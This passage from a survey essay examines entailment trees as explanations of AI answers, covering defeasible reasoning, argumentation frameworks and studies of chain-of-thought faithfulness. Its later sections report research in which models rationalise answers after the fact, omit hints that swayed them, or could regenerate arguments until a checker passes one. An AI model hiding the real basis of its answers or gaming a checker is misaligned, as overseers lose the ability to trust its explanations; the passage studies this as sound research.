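It is also unclear whether Balcan and colleagues' assumptions fit entailment trees. They assume that one of the candidate rules always agrees with the expert who labels the steps, and they leave noisy labels as an open problem. Weir and colleagues' raters often disagreed despite detailed instructions, so there may be no such rule. The expert also has to find the first bad step in each training argument, which may be impossible if the model's knowledge exceeds that of any available expert. A complete list of correct arguments could replace the expert, but an argument in ordinary English can usually be worded in too many ways to list.

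### Tests with people

Barnes and Christiano's physics debates show that obfuscation can happen with human judges, but individual examples can't show how often it succeeds.

Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, in *ProofTeller*, tested whether access to a full proof leads to better explanations. They gave two language models either a complete, formally verified proof or only its premises, and asked for a short message explaining the conclusion. Seven experts compared 120 pairs of messages:

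| Subject | Pairs | Message from full proof better | Message from premises better | Tied or no majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell biology | 40 | 17.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Recipes | 40 | 20.0% | 17.5% | 62.5% |
| Drone flights | 40 | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

The proofs helped a lot with drones, where the models needed to turn raw flight data into a clear warning. In biology they did more harm than good. In one pair of messages, most experts strongly preferred the one that named a specific cancer, glioblastoma, over the one that referred only to "cancer models". Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that the detail made the message more credible, although the two meant nearly the same thing. A specific but false detail might have a similar effect.

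They also asked nine models to pick the most important steps in each proof. Most of the models chose steps close to the conclusion, while people chose steps from all levels. A judge who relies on a model's summary of a tree may therefore never see a false premise far from the conclusion.

All the conclusions in this study followed from their premises, so the ratings don't show whether people can catch a wrong argument. The people who rated Entailer's proofs also saw only correct answers. None of these studies included a direct test of entailment trees, in which people would judge right and wrong answers, with and without trees, and some of the trees would be wrong but written to persuade.

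In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes argued that experiments should use well-trained judges and test whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether a method beats a baseline by a significant margin. Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate. If judges rejected all of 300 persuasive wrong trees, their true error rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate a model with 200 independent attempts would usually get at least one wrong tree accepted. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 20,000, the judges would have to reject about 60,000 wrong trees in a row.

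## Which good arguments do not fit strict entailment?

Strict entailment is *monotonic*, which means that adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid. If a set of premises $\Gamma$ entails a conclusion $\varphi$, then so does any larger set:

$$\Gamma \models \varphi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Gamma \cup \Delta \models \varphi.$$

If $\Gamma$ strictly entails $\varphi$, adding premises cannot undo the entailment. Any situation in which all the premises in the larger set are true also makes those in $\Gamma$ true, and therefore $\varphi$. A judge who has correctly approved a strictly valid step never has to recheck it, though new information can still show that a premise is false.

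Most arguments outside mathematics do not fit strict entailment, because new information can undermine their conclusions even when the premises remain true. *Defeasible Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noticed this in contract law, where special circumstances can defeat a claim even though the agreement meets the standard definition of a contract. Similarly, a doctor may reasonably diagnose flu from a fever and a cough, then drop the diagnosis after seeing a test result. In an everyday example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), people sitting around a rectangular table are probably in a work meeting, but that conclusion no longer holds if they are toddlers.

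The word "usually" makes the airport argument defeasible too. New runways usually reduce congestion, so a new runway will probably reduce it here. If we add the premise that the airport's controllers already handle as many flights as they safely can, the conclusion is no longer reasonable, even though the original premises may all still be true.

### Two ways to defeat an argument

The philosopher John Pollock called information that overturns a defeasible argument a *defeater*, and distinguished two kinds with an example in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Suppose you have seen many white swans and conclude that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His testimony is a *rebutting* defeater because it is a reason to think your conclusion false. Simon, whom you trust, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's testimony is an *undercutting* defeater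 of the argument from Herbert's testimony. It removes your reason for believing Herbert, but gives you no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert might be right by accident.

In the airport case, a forecast that congestion will rise would be a rebutting defeater, and finding that all the evidence for P3 comes from roads would be an undercutting one. Checks for contradictions are likely to miss undercutting defeaters, because "the evidence comes from roads" doesn't contradict anything in the tree. A fact-checker who searched for the negation of each premise could easily miss this one for the same reason.

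Simon's remark also restores your original argument about swans, since it disposes of the only objection. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a general theory of which arguments survive when some attack others. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. The most cautious way to decide what to accept is:

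1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Accept every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Here is a small example, with an arrow for each attack:

```
A. New runways usually reduce congestion, so a new runway would reduce it here.
B. The controllers cannot handle more flights, so a new runway would not reduce congestion here.
C. The airport has just hired 40 controllers, so B is out of date.
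```

C ---> B ---> A
```

C has no attackers, so it enters the set first. C attacks B, A's only attacker, so A enters next. The resulting set is {A, C}.

Now add two forecasts that contradict each other:

```
D. Extra flights will fill the new runway within a year.
E. Demand has peaked, so they will not.

C ---> B ---> A <--- D <---> E
```

The cautious method now accepts only C. Nothing accepted so far attacks D, so A has no defence against it. A bolder method looks for the largest sets that contain no conflicts and defend all their members. There are two, {A, C, E} and {C, D}, so whether to accept A depends on which forecast you believe. Pollock would withhold belief here, as you would if two equally reliable people came indoors and disagreed about whether it was raining.

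The calculation is easy to check, but its result depends on which arguments are in the graph and on someone's decisions about which arguments attack which. Pollock points out that further thought can reveal a defeater even without new evidence. An argument may therefore survive only because nobody has looked hard for objections, and a model prompted to support a conclusion will usually leave objections out.

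### Can models find and use defeaters?

*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset in which each example has a premise, a hypothesis and an *update*, a new fact that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. Learning that the dog is a sheep dog strengthens the hypothesis, while learning that the men are studying a tour map weakens it. Crowdworkers wrote about 231,000 updates for ordinary scenes, everyday events and social norms.

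A small RoBERTa model distinguished updates that strengthen an inference from those that weaken it 78–86% of the time, about as well as people. But it scored 65–72% when it was given only the update, so some of its success came from clues in the wording. Writing updates was harder. People judged 62–68% of the updates written by the best model, GPT-2, to have the intended effect, compared with 78–87% of those written by people. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap a great deal.

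A model may recognise a defeater but fail to act on it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave nine models default rules about invented things such as a "Kitylu", then added facts one at a time. After each fact, they asked whether a conclusion still held and, in some puzzles, whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. A program computed the correct answers.

On problems with default rules, once GPT-5.1 had accepted a conclusion, it answered correctly about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the next fact defeated it. On the same problems, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right verdict on the conclusion itself only 20% of the time. In puzzles about categories that inherit properties from larger categories, GPT-5.1 did much better and GPT-5-mini showed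 almost no bias.

Extended reasoning may help. With it, Qwen3-32B was almost equally accurate on supporting and defeating facts; without it, the gap was 67 points. GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning, but GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering and still had the problem, so the remedy isn't dependable. Stronger models are now available, and Sadhu and colleagues did not test people for comparison. Still, a supervisor who shows a model an objection should check whether the conclusion changed, even if the model agrees that the objection is good.

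### The best explanation

*Abduction*, or inference to the best explanation, starts from something observed and concludes that whatever would best explain it is probably true. Detectives, doctors and mechanics do this all the time. Some writers, including those of *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023), class it as a kind of defeasible inference, but it has an additional difficulty for entailment trees. Here are two made-up trees about the same airport:

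Some good arguments support a conclusion without strictly entailing it. For example, if delays doubled in June, resurfacing began in June, and resurfacing can double delays, then there is good reason to think the resurfacing is the main cause of the delays, but the premises don't guarantee it.

The new timetable is the main cause of the delays.
+-- Delays doubled in June.
+-- A fuller timetable began in June, and that can double delays.
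```

All the premises could be true and the two steps are equally good, but the conclusions can't both be true. A judge who sees only one of the trees could easily approve it, because that tree doesn't include the other explanation.

To show that the resurfacing is the *best* explanation, the tree would need premises about other explanations. One might be that delays were just as bad on days with few flights, which counts against the timetable as the cause. The tree would also need a premise that no other explanation is as good, which is hard to check because the right one may be one nobody has thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. The phrase "most effective" leaves the same gap in the original airport tree.

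*Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), by Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues, makes comparing explanations part of the task. A model gets an earlier and a later observation and picks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened in between. For example, if someone leaves a tidy house with a window open and comes home to a mess, the model might have to choose between a burglar and a phone call. In another version, the model writes the explanation itself. Picking the better of two given explanations is much easier than showing that no other explanation exists.

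Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCHE*, tested whether models could extract this kind of reasoning from real science. They took 70 papers published in *Nature Communications* and gave ten models each paper's introduction, along with points from the abstracts it cited. The models had to draw a tree leading to the paper's central idea and label the premises of every step. There were three kinds of step, illustrated here with invented examples:

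| Kind of step | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | A rule: flights over 15 minutes late count as delayed. A case: this flight was 40 minutes late. | This flight counts as delayed. |
| Induction | Cases: delays fell at three airports. A common pattern: all three had added a runway. | New runways reduce delays. |
| Abduction | A phenomenon: delays doubled in June. Knowledge: resurfacing can double delays. | Resurfacing caused the delays. |

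Three language models voted on whether each step followed. On average, only 28% of the tested models' steps were correct, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 41%. Claude Opus 4 covered the most key concepts, about 70%, but only 24% of its steps were correct.

Formatting errors explain much of the models' low scores. A step counted as wrong if its labels didn't fit together, for example if it paired a deductive case with an abductive piece of knowledge. GPT-4o got 16% of all its steps right, but 57–63% of those with valid labels. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, could not follow the science.

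The high scores also need careful interpretation. Grok 3 got 87% of its correctly labelled abductive steps right, but an abductive step in this format contains only one phenomenon and one piece of knowledge. It can't include a rival explanation, so a "correct" step shows at most that the explanation is plausible.

### Two clues that work together

Several pieces of evidence can also justify a conclusion together when no single piece would be enough. Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have an infection, and a doctor will treat a patient only if the chance of infection is at least 90%. Each of two tests is positive for 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones.

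A positive result is therefore eight times as likely if the patient is infected. The odds of infection start at 20 to 80, or 1/4, and each positive result multiplies them by eight:

$$\text{one test: } \tfrac14 \times 8 = 2, \qquad \text{both tests: } \tfrac14 \times 8 \times 8 = 16.$$

Odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a probability of 67%, and odds of 16 to 1 correspond to 94%. The two tests together justify treatment, though neither would alone.

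A system that scores each reason separately will miss this. NLProofS, for example, would keep the step based on one test and discard the step based on the other. Both results could go into a single step, but the verifier would then have to combine them correctly, which also requires the infection rate among such patients before testing. If that rate were only 2%, two positive tests would raise the chance of infection to just 57%, so a tree that omits the rate cannot settle whether to treat.

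The multiplication also assumes that the tests are independent once you know whether the patient is infected. If both react to the same harmless medicine, they may give false positives for the same patients. If they always agree, the second test adds no information and the probability stays at 67%.

### Can better wording fix the problem?

Adding "probably" to the conclusion doesn't make the entailment strict if it means "probably, given everything we know". The airport tree would then conclude that a new runway will probably reduce congestion, but learning about the overworked controllers can make that false while the premises stay true.

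It could instead mean "probably, judging by these premises alone". That is a statement about the premises, so no new fact about the airport can overturn it. But before acting on it, the planner has to assume that nothing else known about the airport matters, and nothing in the tree supports that assumption.

As probable conclusions accumulate, they also become less likely to all be true, as in the lottery paradox. Pollock thought this showed that justification doesn't work like probability. He thought a pollster who is 99% sure of each of 100 answers is plainly justified in reporting the total for each product. That standard seems too lenient if the exact total matters.

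Pollock's practical objection is stronger. The probability that two claims are both true can't be calculated from their separate probabilities alone, so someone has to supply more numbers. For 300 beliefs, about $10^{90}$ combinations might need their own probability. A judge can estimate a few where they matter most, but not all of them.

The other repair is to add a premise such as "nothing unusual happens". This can make the step valid, but only if "unusual" covers everything that could make the conclusion false. The premise then amounts to "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion", the kind of premise Achilles kept writing down for the Tortoise. Listing the exceptions would be more informative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that we haven't met some of them and may not be able to imagine them.

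Either way, someone still has to judge whether this airport is a normal case, and no textbook will have the answer. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a different approach, *circumscription*, which assumes that things are as normal as the available information allows. People then don't have to prove that nothing is unusual, but the reasoning is no longer monotonic, because new information can change what counts as normal.

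### Scoring both sides

A system can include objections to a claim. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote one argument for a claim and one against it. In a larger version, it also wrote one argument for and one against each of those arguments. The model then scored the strength of each argument from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula combined the scores.

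If the supporting arguments have strengths $s_1, \dots, s_m$, their combined strength is

$$s = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - s_i),$$

and the combined strength $a$ of the attacking arguments works the same way. A claim with starting score $v$ ends up with

$$\begin{cases} v + (1-v)(s-a) & \text{if } s \ge a, \\ v - v(a-s) & \text{if } a > s. \end{cases}$$

One claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that they had been controversial, scored 0.85. The attacking argument, about the lack of precise historical records, scored 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, so it counted as true. These scores imply a starting score of about 0.7, so the arguments barely changed it.

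The accuracy figures suggest that this was common. Freedman and colleagues tested several models on 500 claims from each of three datasets, half of them true. These are some of the results, as percentages correct:

| Method | Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | Multi-step questions, GPT-4o mini | Medicine, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask whether the claim is true | 78 | 77 | 85 |
| Chain of thought | 79 | 75 | 85 |
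| Ask for a confidence score | 79 | 74 | 82 |
| Two arguments, starting from that kind of score | 81 | 74 | 83 |
| Two arguments, starting from 0.5 | 74 | 66 | 74 |

Adding arguments to the model's initial confidence changed accuracy by two points at most. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy was lower than when the model answered the question directly. The larger version, which included arguments about the arguments, was no better overall.

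The main advantage is that a user can dispute a particular argument and see what changes. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had scored an argument against it at 0.9. A user who spotted the bad reasoning lowered that score to 0.5, and the verdict changed to true. Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening or adding an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final score.

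This lets separate clues add up, as the two medical tests did, but the formula treats every argument as separate, whether or not it is. Two supporting arguments of strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.75, and five have 0.97, even if all five are the same argument in different words.

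## Does the tree show how the model reached its answer?

In Freedman and colleagues' system, a formula calculates the verdict from the arguments, so the verdict changed when a user lowered the score of a bad argument. Most entailment trees have no such connection to the answer. A model might pick "adding runways" because the exam question was in its training data, then write the airport tree to match. In that case, the model would still pick runways even if someone refuted P3.

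In that case the tree gives a reader reasons to accept the answer, but it doesn't record how the model reached it. The reverse can also happen. If a model picks "runways" because it is the last option on the list, and its explanation accurately reports this, the explanation is faithful but gives a reader no reason to accept the answer.

Papers on entailment trees also use "faithful" in narrower senses. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of a valid argument, while Tafjord and colleagues call reasoning faithful if the answer follows from it. Both senses concern how the parts of a system relate to each other, and neither requires the text to describe what happens inside the language model.

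### Trees written for a given answer

EntailmentWriter starts from the hypothesis, which already contains the answer, so its tree can't have produced the answer. The same is true of any tree that a system builds backward from a single given hypothesis. Each premise is there because it would support the sentence above it, so the tree is a justification of the answer, whether good or bad.

A system can also produce this kind of tree for a false hypothesis, as an early version of Entailer did for the claim that rabbits have six legs. So until somebody checks the tree, its existence is very weak evidence that the model's answer is right.

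The finished Entailer also builds its trees backward, but it builds one for every answer option and then picks the option whose proof scores highest. The trees therefore determine the answer, and if a premise in the winning tree had scored much lower, another option might have won. Tafjord and colleagues call the proofs faithful for this reason, which is fair as a description of the whole system.

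Entailer chooses the answer whose proof scores highest, so the scores do explain why that answer won. But its tree shows only that "a suit of armour is made of steel" scored 0.96, not where that score came from. A reader would also need the losing trees to understand the choice. If the proof for runways scored 0.62 and the proof for giving passengers flight information scored 0.60, the winning tree alone would give a misleading picture of how the system decided.

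Even this limited kind of faithfulness is easy to lose. Tafjord and colleagues tried a version that chose the answer with the highest confidence, whether that confidence came from a proof or from asking the model directly. For 16.8% of OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions, the chosen answer was not the one with the best proof. A user who saw a tree beside one of those answers could easily assume that the answer came from the tree.

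### Selection-inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, tried to make the answer depend on the reasoning by controlling what the model receives at each stage. They had tested language models on 50 reasoning tasks and found them fairly good at single inferences but poor at chaining several together. Their method splits every step into two separate calls to a language model:

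1. *Selection.* The model receives the question and the list of facts, and picks a few facts to combine.
2. *Inference.* The model receives only the selected facts, without the question, and writes one sentence that follows from them.
3. The system adds this sentence to the list of facts and returns to 1.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the last sentence is the answer.

If $q$ is the question and $C_t$ is the list of facts at round $t$, then

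$$s_t = \text{Select}(q, C_t), \qquad i_t = \text{Infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{i_t\}.$$

The question appears in the first formula but not the second, so the model that writes a conclusion can't aim it at the question.

In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The facts include that Greg is a lion, that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white. In the first round, the model selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are often white. In the second, it selects this new sentence and the fact that Greg is a lion, and infers that Greg is white. Neither step is strictly valid, but a reader can see that the conclusion about Greg rests on the facts about Brian.

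At first, Creswell and colleagues let the model write out its selection freely, and it often made up facts. They then had it score how likely each fact on the list was to come next and select the highest-scoring one, repeating this until the selection was complete. This guarantees that every selected fact comes from the list.

The diagram compares this arrangement with two others. An arrow means that one item can influence the next.

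```
A tree for a given answer

   question ---> answer ---> hypothesis ---> tree

One model writes a proof, then an answer

   question, facts ---> proof ---> answer
          |                          ^
          +--------------------------+

Selection-inference

   question, facts ---> selection ---> inference ---> answer
```

In the second arrangement, which includes ordinary chain of thought, the model still has access to the question when it answers, so it can either use the proof or bypass it. Selection-inference prevents the model from bypassing the proof. Creswell and colleagues call the resulting trace *causal*, because each step depends on the one before, and contrast it with post-hoc rationalisation.

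Selection-inference also improved the answers. On ten reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 59% with it and 41% with chain of thought. A model 40 times larger averaged 44% with chain of thought. The small model scored 3% when it answered directly, partly because the marking required the exact wording. It scored 57% when it could choose from a list of options.

### Labels, a halter and a search

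Creswell and Shanahan's later system, which produced the airport argument, fixed several weaknesses of its predecessor. It uses a model trained for each job instead of one general model with different prompts. The selection model outputs only labels such as "sent 3", and a program replaces each label with the sentence itself.

The original method also could not detect when it had finished. The successor adds a model called the *halter*, which works in two stages. First it receives the question and the latest inference, and determines whether they are enough to answer. If so, it receives the inference and the answer options without the question, and picks the option closest to the inference. With the question, it could choose an answer without using the inference. In the airport case, the second stage would receive I2 and the four measures.

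If the halter never determines that there is enough information to answer the question, the system outputs "Unknown". Of the EntailmentBank questions it answered, it got 87.5% right when given only the relevant facts and 83.7% right when irrelevant facts were mixed in.

The last addition is a *value function*, a model that scores how promising a partial argument looks. Creswell and Shanahan trained it on good partial arguments and on copies with one supporting fact swapped for a random one. The system keeps the best $B$ partial arguments, proposes $P$ next steps for each, scores all $B \times P$ results and again keeps the best $B$. This search raised accuracy from 55.9% to 72.9% on EntailmentBank with distractors, and from 38.4% to 63.4% on ProofWriter's depth-5 problems.

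### Taking the facts away

If an answer depends on reasoning from the supplied facts, it should be hard to reach without them. Creswell and Shanahan tested this in two ways. For EntailmentBank, they replaced the facts with those from a different question. For ProofWriter, they kept the rules but removed the facts, so that no valid proof was possible. They compared their system, without the search, with a model trained to write a proof and then an answer, and with a version of EntailmentWriter that they had extended to give answers. These are the percentages answered correctly:

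| System | EntailmentBank, right facts | EntailmentBank, wrong facts | ProofWriter, facts and rules | ProofWriter, rules only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection-inference with halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof, then answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

Selection-inference lost far more accuracy than the other two systems on both tests, so its answers clearly depend on the facts it receives. The other systems' figures are harder to interpret. EntailmentBank questions have four options, so 30.0% and 23.0% are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the difference may arise because selection-inference can answer "Unknown", while the other systems always pick an option.

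The ProofWriter questions are true-or-false, so guessing would give about 50%. EntailmentWriter was already near that level with all the facts, so removing them could lower its score very little. The model that wrote a proof and then an answer gives stronger evidence of a shortcut, because it scored 61.2% with no facts and only about four points more with all of them.

Creswell and Shanahan explain that the 29.5% for selection-inference is low because the system answered "Unknown" 69.7% of the time. It must have got nearly all of the remaining 30% or so right, although no valid argument for those answers existed. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the proof-then-answer model may have picked a rule whose conclusion resembled the question. Selection-inference may have done something similar. If a rule ends "then the cow is green", the inference model could write that the cow is green without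 establishing the rule's conditions, which is the mistake it made about Gary.

### What the separation doesn't settle

The selection model receives the question and, for multiple-choice problems, the options. If something in the network already favours runways, the model can select the runway facts and leave out any about pilots. The answer would then still depend on the trace, but the existing preference for that answer would have shaped the trace. The value function also receives the question, so it could favour the same facts.

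The inference model can also draw on what it learned in training. Suppose it receives "metals conduct electricity" and "a knight wears a suit of armour", and concludes that a suit of armour conducts electricity. The missing premise, that armour is made of metal, comes from the model's stored knowledge. The wrong-facts test would probably not detect this, because facts about another subject give the model little to combine with that knowledge.

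Creswell and colleagues have some better evidence from deduction problems with invented facts. In one, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, so Emily is afraid of mice. Stored knowledge about wolves would not help, and selection-inference answered all of these problems correctly. But each problem needs only one easy inference, and a model is presumably more likely to fill a gap from stored knowledge when the subject is familiar and the gap is small.

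A more basic limit is that separate calls control which text each model receives but don't reveal what happens within a call. "Causal" therefore describes only the connections between calls.

### Testing free-form reasoning

Ordinary chain of thought has no enforced separation, so researchers have to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, edit it, or add something to the prompt that ought to appear in the reasoning.

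In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked for an answer. In a second test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer 82% to 96% of those science questions without reasoning.

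Two of those three sets make up ARC, the source of EntailmentBank's questions. A model that can answer these questions immediately doesn't need a tree, so if it writes one, it quite likely does so after settling on an answer. But Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled could still be faithful, and that reasoning could affect the answer and still be misleading.

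Newer experiments use *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of finding out what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS would answer partway through:

- They interrupted the model and made it answer.
- They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity.
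- They had another model read the reasoning so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

On questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods identified the final answer long before the reader could, while the written reasoning continued as if the question were still open. But on difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved together as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went on. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less clearly. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the text on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

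Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at cases where reasoning had clearly helped. They interrupted three models after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Usually a single sentence moved the model from uncertainty to its final answer. On average, that sentence came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for one model and 43–68% for another, gpt-oss-20b. Much of the remaining reasoning was rechecking that did not change the answer.

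They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same 61% of the time when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the decisive point, and 95% of the time when they changed a fifth of those after it. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence. That seems slightly too strong, because changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers.

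### Problems with these tests

If researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning and the answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the reasoning, but it may also have noticed the mistake. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models recovered the right answer from corrupted reasoning even when the researchers had removed the question, so the models can't simply have started again from the question. By the usual measure, a model that corrects errors in its reasoning looks less faithful than one that carries them through to its answer.

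Another weakness of probes is that they may be detecting the model's next word when they seem to detect its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes at the point just before a model mentioned a wrong option in its reasoning. The probes predicted that option 97% of the time, but the final answer only 22% of the time, barely better than chance. In a different experiment, with a reasoning model and another type of probe, they found the opposite, and they couldn't determine which difference was responsible. Interrupting the model avoids this problem, but it shows only what the model would answer if it had to answer at that point.

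Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could often predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. When they pushed the internal activity towards the opposite decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The reasoning then often justified the new decision, and a reader would have no sign that the researchers had caused that decision.

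### Planted hints

In hint tests, researchers add a clue to the question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the clue probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention this. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. For hints about what the user believes, the overall rate was 53.9%.

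These rates depend on what one counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A simple keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. An entailment tree written for a user is more like the answer than the private reasoning. The private reasoning might include that the user seems to want a runway, while the tree that follows is about pathways and congestion. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this more directly by inserting a motive into the model's reasoning, such as avoiding any mention of Einstein, and checking whether the model later discloses it.

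### The same tests on structured arguments

Creswell and Shanahan ran the wrong-facts test on EntailmentBank itself. For editing, truncation and hints, the closest match to an entailment tree is in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The model in that paper splits a question into smaller ones, answers those, and combines the answers. For example, it splits the question of whether one band formed before another into questions about when each band formed.

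In one version, the model does all of this in a single conversation. In the other, called *factored decomposition*, it answers each smaller question in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared both with ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 questions, including some from OpenBookQA and HotpotQA:

| | Chain of thought | Smaller questions, one conversation | Smaller questions, separate conversations |
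| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question made the answer depend much more on the written steps. But within a single conversation, splitting didn't protect the model from the user's suggestion, which reduced its accuracy even more than with chain of thought. Splitting helped only when the model answered the smaller questions in separate conversations that didn't include the suggestion. This suggests that writing reasoning as a tree isn't enough to make it faithful, and that what is in the model's context as it writes each part matters more.

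Separate conversations also did better on the truncation test. A different bias, in which the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods. All these results come from one 2023 model. The model may also have followed inserted mistakes because it was bad at detecting them, which could account for part of the 33.6%.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an editing test on PrOntoQA, whose short chains of inference are close to entailment trees. They swapped a name or category in one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how the model's preference for the correct answer changed. If $L$ is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best alternative, their measure is

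$$\frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{edited}}}{|L_{\text{original}}|} \times 100.$$

A gap that falls from 4 to 1 scores 75, and one that grows from 4 to 6 scores −50. Llama 3.1 averaged 84, so it relied heavily on the steps. Gemma 2 averaged −52 while answering 99% of the problems correctly. It was more confident in the right answer after the damage, so the proof as written did not produce its answers. Both models are small, and neither is a reasoning model. Still, two models can write equally good proofs of the same conclusion when only one of them uses its proof to reach it.

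### Does it matter, if the argument can be checked?

Zhang and colleagues hold that someone who only has to decide whether to accept a claim doesn't need faithfulness. Mathematicians don't reject a proof just because its author guessed the theorem before proving it.

Making a model depend on its written steps can also reduce its accuracy. Factored decomposition scored about four points below chain of thought. In Creswell and Shanahan's tests with distractors, selection-inference scored 72.9%, while a model that wrote whole proofs freely and used the same halter and search scored 76.2%. The freer model invented facts in 40% of the problems, but someone who planned to check every fact might accept that.

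On this view, tests of faithfulness can even distract from the check that matters, because text can help a model without being an argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions a program can check. When they scrambled some of the words in the training solutions, the models answered just as accurately, but none of their written solutions was valid. Even models trained on perfect solutions gave invalid ones for 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems.

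The case for wanting a faithful tree is that checks on ordinary-language arguments are seldom complete. Most such arguments are defeasible, so they depend on what the author left out. A model could produce the same tree, with no objections to the conclusion that runways would help, in two ways. If it considered everything relevant before reaching that conclusion, the absence of objections is mildly reassuring. If it started with the conclusion and collected support, their absence is no reassurance.

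Faithfulness also affects how much a reader should trust a checker that sometimes misses mistakes. If a model reasons before it answers, a wrong answer gets a passing tree only when the model happens to make a mistake that the checker misses. But a model that starts from the answer can keep generating trees until one passes, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

So the disagreement depends partly on how good the checking is. How the model found the answer hardly matters when the steps are strict, the premises are sourced and the judge is reliable, but it matters more as the steps get looser and the judge gets weaker. Even a perfectly faithful tree needs checking, because it may record a false belief about copper.

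Better checking can't help someone who wants to know about the model rather than the claim. Lanham and colleagues say one reason to study faithfulness is that knowing why a model gave an answer helps people judge how far to rely on it, especially in fields like medicine. Suppose the airport prompt mentions that the user owns a construction company, and this tips the model towards recommending a runway. The model writes a tree about congestion, and every sentence in it is true. The planner may still be right to build the runway. But the same model may also recommend construction at the next airport, where the case is weaker, and checking this tree would not reveal that. Someone would have to ask the question again without mentioning the company and see whether the recommendation changed.

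## What happened to entailment trees after chain-of-thought?

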